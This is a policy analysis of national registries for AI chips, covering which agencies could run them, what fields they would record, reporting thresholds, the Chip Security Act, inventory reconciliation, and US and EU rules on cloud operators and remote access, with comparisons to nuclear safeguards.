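Governments could give these powers to a new agency or add them to an existing one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, already has much of the enforcement power needed. Under a 2018 law it licenses exports, requires exporters to keep records and can issue subpoenas. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. But its powers mostly cover goods that cross a border or change hands abroad, so a company that buys American chips and uses them in Texas does not have to give it an inventory. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports.

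In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that came close to a registry. It would have required quarterly reports from developers of the largest models and owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The rule depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the rule became final. Egypt began with a decree and later passed an act of parliament, but a compute authority should have a statute from the start.

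An AI safety institute has the technical knowledge that an export office lacks. Britain set up its institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 without statutory powers, and its access to unreleased models has depended on developers' consent. It belongs to the science and technology department, which also aims to grow the AI industry. Developers might be less willing to give the institute access if it became an enforcer, and its experience testing models does little to prepare it for counting servers.

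Energy regulators know where electricity is used. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 to 500 H100s. The reports cover energy and water use but not chips, and sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. Telecoms regulators are often better protected from political pressure. Britain's Ofcom, for example, is separate from ministers and from the companies it regulates. It can demand information from communications providers and fine them, but a firm that only rents out computing capacity is not normally a communications provider.

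The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply to models, so a company that owns 100,000 chips and rents them all to others has nothing to report. A developer with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would have to train a single model for about 290 days before it had to notify the Commission.

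| Candidate | Most useful existing power | Main gap | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control office (US) | Licences, subpoenas and criminal penalties | Chips bought and used at home | The parent department promotes exports |
| AI safety institute (UK) | Technical access by agreement | No power to compel anyone | The parent department promotes AI, and access depends on goodwill |
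| Energy regulator (EU rules) | Compulsory reports from medium-sized data centers | No chip counts or owners; defence sites exempt | Energy ministries may be courting large customers |
| Telecoms regulator (UK) | Information demands and fines | Most compute providers fall outside its remit | Few, but it may have little interest in chips |
| EU AI Office | Document demands and large fines | Holders who do not develop models | The Commission also funds AI computing centers |

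The export control office has the best starting point, since it already deals with chip sellers and knows how to investigate false paperwork. South Korea shows how to separate export control from promotion. Its NSSC, which is outside the trade ministry, both licenses nuclear exports and oversees domestic safeguards, so one body can track material from its arrival in the country until it leaves. A government that prefers to leave the export office where it is can still protect the independence of the registry unit within it. The IAEA describes a national authority in which the director for safeguards and security can decide safeguards questions without the other directors' approval. In the EU, export licensing is largely a national task, so the AI Office would need new legislation to get access to the export records or to place the duty on holders.

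### Classified compute

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want their chips left out of the registry. They can argue that a list of their data centers would show enemies what to attack, and that the size of a cluster reveals what it can do. They also have enough influence to block a law that ignores them. A registry of only civilian chips would still catch illegal resale and unregistered companies, which is most of what a government needs it for domestically.

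An exemption for military and classified computing would remove the chips that other governments care most about. It would also end up covering chips it shouldn't, for instance if a company signed a small defense contract and then declared its whole data center classified. American officials suspected Chungshan, a military research institute in Taiwan, of secret enrichment work. A civilian authority barred from military institutes could not have checked.

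Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, chiefly submarine propulsion. The state must tell the IAEA beforehand and promise not to use the material for weapons. Safeguards stop only while the material is in that use, and the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. The IAEA learns nothing classified about the submarine. A critic writing for InDepthNews argues that this still creates a two-tier system, as Australia and Brazil pursue nuclear-powered submarines while other states remain under full safeguards.

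The same approach would let a registry count classified chips without locating them. Suppose sales and customs records show 500,000 chips entering a country. Owners have exported or scrapped 20,000 of them and civilian holders have registered 410,000, which leaves 70,000. The national account balances if the defence ministry declares a total of 70,000. If it declares only 50,000, somebody has to find the other 20,000.

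A ministry could, however, look at the gap and declare whatever number of chips closes it. To prevent this, the ministry would have to declare chips as it acquired them, before the authority had drawn up the balance, and the exemption would have to apply to particular chips rather than to a company or a building. A small group of inspectors with security clearance could check serial numbers on site and report only whether the total was right. The IAEA similarly advises that national rules should continue to account for nuclear material it has exempted from safeguards.

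Keeping the location and use of classified chips secret therefore need not make the registry meaningless, but leaving the chips out of the count would. Foreign governments would still have to trust the inspectors' total, and a military that considers even the total secret would refuse the arrangement. In that case the registry could support domestic enforcement but would do little to reassure foreign governments.

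### Independence and political weight

An independent authority might be too weak to obtain the data. A new agency with no minister to defend it would face some of the world's richest companies, as well as defence ministries accustomed to refusing questions. A powerful ministry can offer companies export licences, subsidies and land, and withhold them from any that do not cooperate. Companies also share information voluntarily when relations are friendly. Bernabei and colleagues note that leading American developers volunteered to report vulnerabilities and their models' capabilities to the government, and they might be less forthcoming with an enforcer.

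The nuclear cases only partly support this argument. South Korea's science ministry sponsored nuclear research but says it did not know about the laser enrichment. Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority belonged to an important ministry but lacked power over other holders of nuclear material. An agency's influence also does not make up for an unclear law, as the FBI found when Apple refused to unlock the phone.

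Egypt's authority, however, got its new powers from the president, and such political backing is hard to replace. The IAEA suggests placing the authority high in the government, for example under the prime minister's office or parliament, where it can be independent of the sponsoring ministry without being isolated. Both Egypt and South Korea eventually put their regulators under the prime minister. This protects the authority from other ministers but not from the prime minister, who may be the AI industry's strongest supporter. The rules for dismissing the authority's head and the security of its budget therefore matter as much as its place in the government.

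Written agreements with other agencies can partly make up for a national body's lack of authority. In one country the IAEA describes, a committee set up by the prime minister and coordinated by the safeguards authority drew up protocols with the foreign ministry, customs and universities. A compute authority could make similar agreements to get import records from customs and reports of unusual loads from electricity regulators, so that it would still have some information if a company refused to answer.

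Egypt strengthened its authority's powers six years before it opened an independent regulator. A government that needs a compute registry quickly could likewise start it inside an existing ministry, with full legal powers, as long as the founding statute set a date for it to leave.

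## What a national compute registry would record

Each entry in a compute registry could record the chip's model and identifier, its holder, its beneficial owner (whoever ultimately controls the holder), its location, and the date and type of each change. These are fewer fields than nuclear accounts need. The law would have to specify them and set a threshold above which holders must register their chips.

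### The fields and how to falsify them

Suppose a leasing company controlled by an investment fund buys 4,000 H100s and places them in another firm's data center. The registry would list the leasing company as the holder, the fund as the beneficial owner, and the data center as the location. The data center firm would separately report who rents the chips.

Each chip's identifier lets the registry's staff count the chip once, follow it from holder to holder and compare its entry with the maker's sales records. A cheat can move a printed serial number to an older chip or a dummy. Software can read a number from the chip, but whoever controls the server might alter the reply. A secret key that the maker builds into the chip is harder to fake. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's list. To pass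 this test, a cheat would have to extract the key or relay the random number to the real chip elsewhere.

The rules also have to define what counts as one chip. A typical AI server contains eight GPUs, and a technician can replace one without changing the server's serial number. If the registry listed only servers, its accounts could still balance after someone removed GPUs one at a time.

A chip's capacity depends on its model, so a registry would convert each chip's capacity into a common unit such as the H100 equivalent. A chip that performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would count as about 2.5. A holder who declared 1,000 of these as H100s would report the right number of chips but leave out the capacity of 1,500 H100s. The maker's records would reveal this, as would a speed test during an inspection.

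A registry would record the holder's name so that the authority knows whom to question about the chips and whom to fine. A smuggler could register chips to a shell company and dissolve it before anyone investigates. Recording the beneficial owner would partly address this, since it can reveal that ten small holders are really one large one, or that a buyer belongs to a firm under sanctions. But beneficial ownership is also the hardest field to check by inspecting the chips. Anti-money-laundering rules commonly require companies to name anyone who owns more than 25 percent of the shares, so five partners with 20 percent each would all go unnamed. Other owners pay a nominee to sign for them. Bank records and leases are better evidence of who paid for the chips and who can decide to move them.

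A registry has to record the building where each chip is kept, and preferably the room, because inspectors cannot search a whole city. The obvious fraud is to register chips at one site and run them at another. A holder could also show inspectors the same chips at two sites on different days. Inspectors can defeat this second fraud by recording each chip's identifier or by counting the chips at both sites on the same day.

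The record of changes should distinguish deliveries, sales, moves, repairs, exports, thefts and destruction. The registry can use these entries to calculate how many chips a holder should have, as a book inventory does for nuclear material. False entries for destruction are the most dangerous, as South Korea's false discard report showed. Before accepting a write-off, a registry could require an approved recycler to confirm the chips' identifiers. Repairs need a time limit, or a chip could stay "in repair" for years. Both parties should report a sale, so that a missing or backdated entry from one conflicts with the other's record.

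### How many chips should trigger registration

A registry would have two thresholds. The first sets how powerful a chip must be to count, which keeps phones and game consoles off the register. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than one in 400,000 of all chips. The second sets how many of these chips a holder may have before it must report them.

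One way to choose the number is to ask how long a holder just below it would need for a training run that the government cares about. The time is

t = C / (n × r × u),

where C is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of chips, r is the peak speed of each and u is the share of that speed achieved in practice. The table assumes H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 percent of peak speed and a run of 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

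| Threshold | Where it comes from | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 equivalents | The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence | About 5 years |
| 400 to 500 H100s (500 kilowatts) | The EU's energy reports from data centers | About 2 months |
| 100,000 H100s | The reporting rule that the US proposed in 2024 | About 7 hours |

The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university departments and small companies. The figure makes sense only alongside the draft's limits on training, which would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A group with 16 H100s would need five years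 to reach the ban but only 18 days to reach the approval level, so small violations would still be possible under this threshold.

A registry meant only to catch illegal resale could set a much higher threshold. But any threshold applied to each holder gives holders a reason to split their chips. If registration starts at 1,000 chips, a company can put 900 in each of three subsidiaries and report nothing. The registry could add up all the chips under one beneficial owner, but beneficial ownership is its least reliable field. INFCIRC/153 avoids the problem by capping exemptions for the country as a whole. The cap for plutonium and enriched uranium combined is one kilogram, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment.

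Another solution is to make chip makers and sellers report every powerful chip, whatever the size of the order, and ask only large holders for regular updates. The three subsidiaries would then appear in the seller's reports even though they filed none themselves. The registry would lose track of the chips only when a small holder resold them.

### Who reports, to whom and how often

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a method for verifying limits on AI training, so that inspectors would know whose chips to sample. In one version that Belfield recounts, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Most later designs start with who has the chips rather than what the chips are doing.

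The research group Convergence Analysis studied a narrower American registry in 2024. Chip vendors would register their chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, and report transfers to it. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so registration would need the cooperation of only two or three firms. Reports of sales between two foreign companies would be much harder to obtain. American law had no precedent for requiring them, and Convergence Analysis thought the government would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A company that refused to report could lose access to American chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as surveillance.

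Its count of two or three firms leaves a gap because, by its own description of the market, most other designers of AI chips rent out access to their chips and never sell them, so there is no transfer to report. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement covers some of these chips. His minimum list of reporting firms is Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest buyers and several of which design their own chips. The list omits AMD, but TSMC's reports could reveal the chips it makes for AMD.

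Under Belfield's agreement, the United States and its allies would track each chip from fabrication to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. In a second phase, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. This "chain of custody" would give each seller a reason to vet the next buyer. Auditors would also make random visits to factories, suppliers and data centers. Belfield argues that they would not need to visit every seller, because the largest training runs need so many chips that auditors would probably detect some of the diversion. This argument is reasonable for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but much less so for one of 1,000.

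The draft agreement on superintelligence starts with chips already in use. Intelligence and police agencies in the participating countries would look for them using mandatory reports, sales records and inspections, while a technical body coordinated verification. The chips would then move to monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access.

| Design | Who reports | To whom | When | What it could miss |
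|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Vendors, then anyone transferring chips | BIS | On registration and at each transfer | Chips that their designers keep; resale abroad unless US law changes |
| Belfield | Makers, sellers and resellers, with six firms as a minimum | A registry run by the US and its allies | At each transfer, until destruction | Chips made outside the participating countries |
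| Draft agreement | Holders, under mandatory reporting | Authorities of the participating states | At first declaration, then under continuing monitoring | Clusters of 16 H100 equivalents or fewer |

The proposals from Convergence Analysis and Belfield rely mainly on reports of transfers. Errors in such reports accumulate, so a compute registry should probably also require complete inventories, as nuclear accounting does. Holders could report each change within 30 days, as states do to the IAEA, and send a full list of chip identifiers once a year. A quarterly list, as in the American proposal of 2024, would give a holder less time to lend chips to a hidden site between counts, and would cost little more if software can collect the identifiers.

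### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest American legislation comes to such a system. House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, and a House committee later approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. Its sponsors hoped to catch smugglers, and the House Select Committee on China's text also suggests that better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. INFCIRC/153 offers a similar bargain to states that keep good accounts.

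The Chip Security Act's text has become more flexible about how to track chips. An August 2025 version required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025), while the June 2026 version required one that enables "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose this requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the department choose among about four methods. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, however, the head of the select committee on China praises the bill for "implementing location verification", which is only one of the options.

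An on-site audit or inventory at the customer's approved address comes closest to nuclear practice. An inspector can establish which building the chips are in and whether somebody has replaced them with dummies. The March text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a holder who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. She is right that the wording does not guarantee surprise, though the department could order random visits.

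An attestation is a signed statement about a chip. If the customer signs it, it is a self-report, and its reliability depends on the customer's honesty. If the chip signs it with a built-in key, the signature shows which chip produced it but does not, on its own, show where that chip is.

A location signal supplies that information by timing the answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures the delay t before the signed reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

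d ≤ 200 × t / 2.

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The holder can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a distant chip cannot be made to appear nearby unless somebody has copied its key. Real networks also add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from the data centers across the strait in Malaysia, or to fill in a registry field for the chip's building.

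Chip companies objected that the tracking was not feasible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that it was technically doable. Nvidia already had a tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but it gave no starting date. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, about half a percent of the 20 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted.

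This is strong evidence that such a system can be built, but smugglers may still be able to defeat it. In 2024 Convergence Analysis judged that security features in the chips would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed, so it expected the government to leave them out of a registry. Nvidia's customers install its tool themselves, and smugglers have a strong incentive not to install it.

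The act would also leave many chips out of a registry. It applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so chips already in foreign data centers would go unrecorded until they moved. Egypt's first declaration left out some uranium in the same way. The act doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so if it passes, the American government could have better records of Nvidia's chips in Malaysia than of those in Virginia.

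Congress has not yet passed the act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and congressional leaders could release the final text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. The final wording matters a great deal. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, and only inventory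 monitoring would produce something like a register.

### What governments already count

Governments collect some figures on computing capacity. China's industry ministry, for example, publishes national totals in operations per second. Such a total is useful for planning power stations and subsidies, but inspectors cannot match it to a particular delivery or use it to choose a site to inspect. It is also hard to convert into a number of chips. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a data center's total depends heavily on which the statisticians use.

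The EU's energy reports, by contrast, identify individual data centers, which an inspector could visit, but not the chips inside. The American export office has records of the chips it has licensed for sale abroad and their approved customers. Together, a site list, a capacity total and a file of licences would be a fair start on a registry, but three different governments hold them.

A government could also keep a detailed chip inventory for its armed forces or economic planners and never publish it. Published statistics are therefore a poor guide to what states know about their own chips, though they do show what other states can check.

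### Matching 126,000, 120,000 and 118,500

Suppose a state declares that it had 120,000 AI chips on 31 December. Suppliers' records show 126,000 delivered to it by that date, and inspectors find 118,500 at the declared sites. All three figures use the same definition of a chip.

| Comparison | Gap | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered minus declared | 6,000 | Chips still in customs, replacements for faulty chips, exports, holders below the threshold | An undeclared data center, or a military one that the government left out |
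| Declared minus counted | 1,500 | Chips away for repair, spares in a storeroom | Illegal sales, or entries for chips that had already gone |
| Delivered minus counted | 7,500 | Any of the above | Any of the above |

The registry's staff would start with the paperwork. Perhaps customs had 2,400 of the chips on 31 December, suppliers had shipped 1,600 to replace faulty ones returned to the factory, and universities below the threshold have 1,100. That would explain 5,100 of the 6,000 and leave 900. Of the 1,500 that the inspectors did not find, a repair firm might have 1,200, leaving 300.

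A gap of 900 chips is only 0.7 percent of the deliveries, and the operators of a bulk nuclear plant might accept a discrepancy of that size. But 900 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 32 days, which would be a serious violation under the draft agreement. The same gap would be a bookkeeping problem for a registry designed to find clusters of 10,000 chips. The authority has to decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation, or it will be tempted to set the threshold after seeing the result.

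Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the staff compare identifiers and find that 119,000 chips appear in both the declaration and the suppliers' records. The suppliers' records include 7,000 chips that the state did not declare, and the declaration includes 1,000 that are not in the suppliers' records. The totals still differ by 6,000, but the staff now have 8,000 chips to explain. The 1,000 missing from the suppliers' records may be second-hand imports, or invented entries that somebody added to make the gap look smaller.

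The same can happen at the sites. If 500 of the 118,500 chips the inspectors counted are not on the register, 2,000 declared chips are missing rather than 1,500, and the inspectors would not discover this if they counted chips without checking identifiers.

The count would also have to be complete. If 1,500 of the 120,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing, but they would learn little about the total. Four missing chips in a sample of 300 are consistent with anything from about 400 to 4,000 missing overall. A sample is therefore enough to decide whether to investigate, but the investigation needs the complete list.

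All this work concerns chips that appear in the state's own accounts or its suppliers'. Suppose the state also has 50,000 chips in an undeclared building, of which 20,000 were smuggled and 30,000 came from its own factories. Suppliers recorded the smuggled chips as deliveries to another country and never handled the domestic ones. The government declared neither group, and the inspectors visited only declared sites. The figures therefore remain 126,000, 120,000 and 118,500, although the state has over 40 percent more chips than it declared.

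Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China. If the country that first received the 20,000 smuggled chips keeps a registry, its inspectors should find that many fewer chips than the suppliers delivered, which is a clue to where the chips went. The 30,000 domestic chips create no shortage in any country's accounts. An outsider would have to estimate their number from what the factories consume, such as silicon wafers, imported machines and memory, or find the building.

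## Reporting by cloud and data center operators

Even if inspectors find all 120,000 declared chips and every identifier matches the register, the government still doesn't know who has been using them. This question rarely comes up at a nuclear plant, because nobody can use the material without having it. A foreign utility may own uranium at an enrichment plant, but it can't use the uranium as fuel until the plant ships it, and the shipment is recorded in two countries' accounts. A data center's customer, however, can rent thousands of chips from another continent, train a model and download it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and can be downloaded in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A register of chips would show no change, because no chip has moved.

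Any national account depends on operator records because operators make them on site, as the work happens. An inspector who visits in October can count the chips but cannot observe who rented them in March. A state's declaration is largely a sum of these records, and they may be the only evidence left of how the chips were used.

### What a compute provider knows

A compute provider knows the name on the customer's account, how the customer pays, which chips it has assigned to the customer and for how many hours, and how much data has passed in and out. It needs most of this to bill the customer, so it would keep the records even if no law required them.

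The provider knows much less about what the customer is doing. A customer that rents whole servers installs its own software and can encrypt its data. Steady power use and heavy traffic between chips suggest training, but a large scientific simulation can look similar. The provider also may not know who the customer really is. A company founded last month can have a genuine address and a working bank account while its owner acts for somebody else.

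Often no single company has all the records. In a "colocation" data center, one firm owns the building and others bring their own servers. The landlord knows how much power each tenant draws but not who the tenant's customers are. Some owners sell access to their chips through a reseller, and then the owner knows only the reseller. A law should therefore require every company that sells access, including resellers, to identify its customers, and require landlords to name their tenants.

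Billing records can rule some things out even when nobody knows the customer's purpose. If a customer uses h chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of r operations per second, it cannot have performed more than

3,600 × h × r

operations. A customer with 2,000 H100s for 60 days has used 2.88 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is at most about 10²⁵ operations, and about 4 × 10²⁴ at a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed. The customer cannot have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on those chips, though it might have done part of the work there and the rest elsewhere.

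### Capacity, customers and use

Operators could report their capacity, their customers, or how their chips are used. In a capacity report, an operator might state that a site has 20,000 H100s. This resembles a nuclear inventory, and an inspector can check it by counting the chips. In a customer report, the operator might add that a named company has rented 2,000 of them since 1 March. Checking this means comparing contracts, payments and company registers, much as a bank does under "know-your-customer" rules. In a use report, the operator might state that the company spent 2.5 million chip-hours training a language model and the rest of its chip-hours serving the model to the public.

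Reports on customers are harder to verify and more intrusive than reports on capacity, and reports on use are more so than either. Quarterly reports are enough for capacity, which changes slowly, but they could miss a customer who comes and goes within a week. To stop smuggling, a state mainly needs capacity reports. To keep a foreign company from renting hardware it may not buy, the state also needs customer reports. It needs reports on use only if it limits training.

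### Registries of chip use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done and a verifier checks the entries. The data center then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. How a verifier can check the entries depends on how detailed they are.

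In a low-detail registry, an entry might give only the customer, the number of chips, the hours and a broad category such as training or inference (running a finished model). A verifier can check that the total hours don't exceed what the chips could supply, and can compare the categories with measurements of power and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements like power use would expose a well-resourced state disguising its training. They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips, for example by wiring them in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a model produces but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. A verifier could then confirm the category by inspecting the cables.

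A high-detail registry would also identify the program, the data and saved copies of the model, so that a verifier could rerun part of the job and check whether it produced the same result. This gives much better assurance, because an operator would have to invent a false job that really ran as described. It also exposes an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would rerun the work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is a demanding requirement.

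Under either design, the verifier has to account for nearly all of a data center's computing time. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 H100-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million H100-hours in 30 days, so the verifier has to account for more than 90 percent of them to exclude such a run. But a developer can save a partly finished run and continue it the next month. Over a year the data center supplies 87.6 million H100-hours, and the verifier has to account for more than 99.2 percent of them.

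In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a detailed registry for a different purpose, to show that AI companies have shifted computing away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log every workload's type, user, model, data, kind of chip and GPU-hours, and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They argue that the basic version could not withstand cheating by companies, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

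Whether a registry with an error of that size is adequate depends on the agreement. The error would hardly matter for a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but it would matter a great deal for a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations. If 6 percent of chip-hours in the data center with 10,000 H100s went unexplained, a developer could use them to complete a prohibited run in about seven weeks.

Some reporting of use already happens voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor such figures. Until that monitoring begins, the figures are a self-report of the kind that a level I national authority would accept. A government also cannot learn about the other customers of the same data centers from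 one developer's summary, even a truthful one.

### The 2023 order, the customer rule and the EU reports

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports of both capacity and use. Developers had to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report who held the finished model, how they protected it and how it had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own.

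The cluster threshold, about 100,000 H100s, applied only to machines in a single data center connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. If a company had 60,000 H100s at each of two sites, neither site would have met the threshold, even though the company had 120,000 in total.

The order also required the department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. As Bernabei and colleagues explain, the aim was to find out whether foreigners were using American data centers to train AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to have a written program for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have collected names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses from which customers logged in. If a provider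 learned that a foreigner was training a large model with potential for malicious hacking, it would have had 15 days to report it.

This rule was not final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But its identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term and did not revoke. That order concerned hackers who rented American servers, so the proposed checks covered cloud services of every kind, even free trials. This scope is far too broad for a compute registry, because a student abroad who rented one ordinary server would have gone through the same identification as a company with 10,000 GPUs.

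The EU's energy reporting requirement for data centers above 500 kilowatts has outlasted the American rules. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May. Under a 2024 regulation, operators report their electricity and water use, their name, the data center's location, the capacity of its servers and storage, and the volume of data entering and leaving. The Commission collects the reports in a European database and publishes only aggregates. Operators do not have to name their customers, and traffic totals don't show whether a site hosts a video service or trains a model. Still, the reports show that governments can make thousands of ordinary data centers report every year.

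### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States had long treated renting out a computer as different from exporting one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

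The Bureau of Industry and Security first addressed remote access indirectly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, changed how it reviews licences for certain chips sold to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the review covers the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping unauthorised users from logging in.

In November the bureau went much further with an interim final rule, RIN 0694-AK50, which it published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its main provision concerns customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now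 needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides such customers with a "significant volume" of computing power. The bureau will decide applications case by case. (The rule also requires licences for chips going to five named countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so

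12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both, because TPP multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Using TPP avoids the ambiguity of national totals in operations per second. About 300 chips would reach the threshold if each were two and a half times as fast as an H100.

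The rule closes the gap that the 2023 order left between sites by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. If a data center bought its chips for local customers, its owner or operator also needs a licence once it starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company. Data centers that had such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. That seems fair, since operators could have relied on the bureau's own opinions.

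The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that recommend products to online shoppers. This exception depends on use, so an operator cannot rely on it without learning something about what its customer is running. Because a recommender and a language model can run on the same chips, the operator may have no evidence of use except what the customer tells it.

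The rule requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and infers that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator is therefore still at risk if it deliberately avoids asking who is behind a new company with a very large order. It has a much better defence if it asks, checks the documents and is deceived by a good forgery.

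None of this creates a registry, because the bureau will see the customers for whom somebody applies for a licence, but operators will keep their files on everyone else until an investigator asks for them. The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, and it suits that purpose better than it suits a national accounting of compute.

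| Rule | Capacity | Customer identity | Use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second at one site | Left to a separate rule | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US cloud rule, 2024 | None | Every foreign customer of an American provider | Some large training runs by foreigners | Still a proposal when the order fell |
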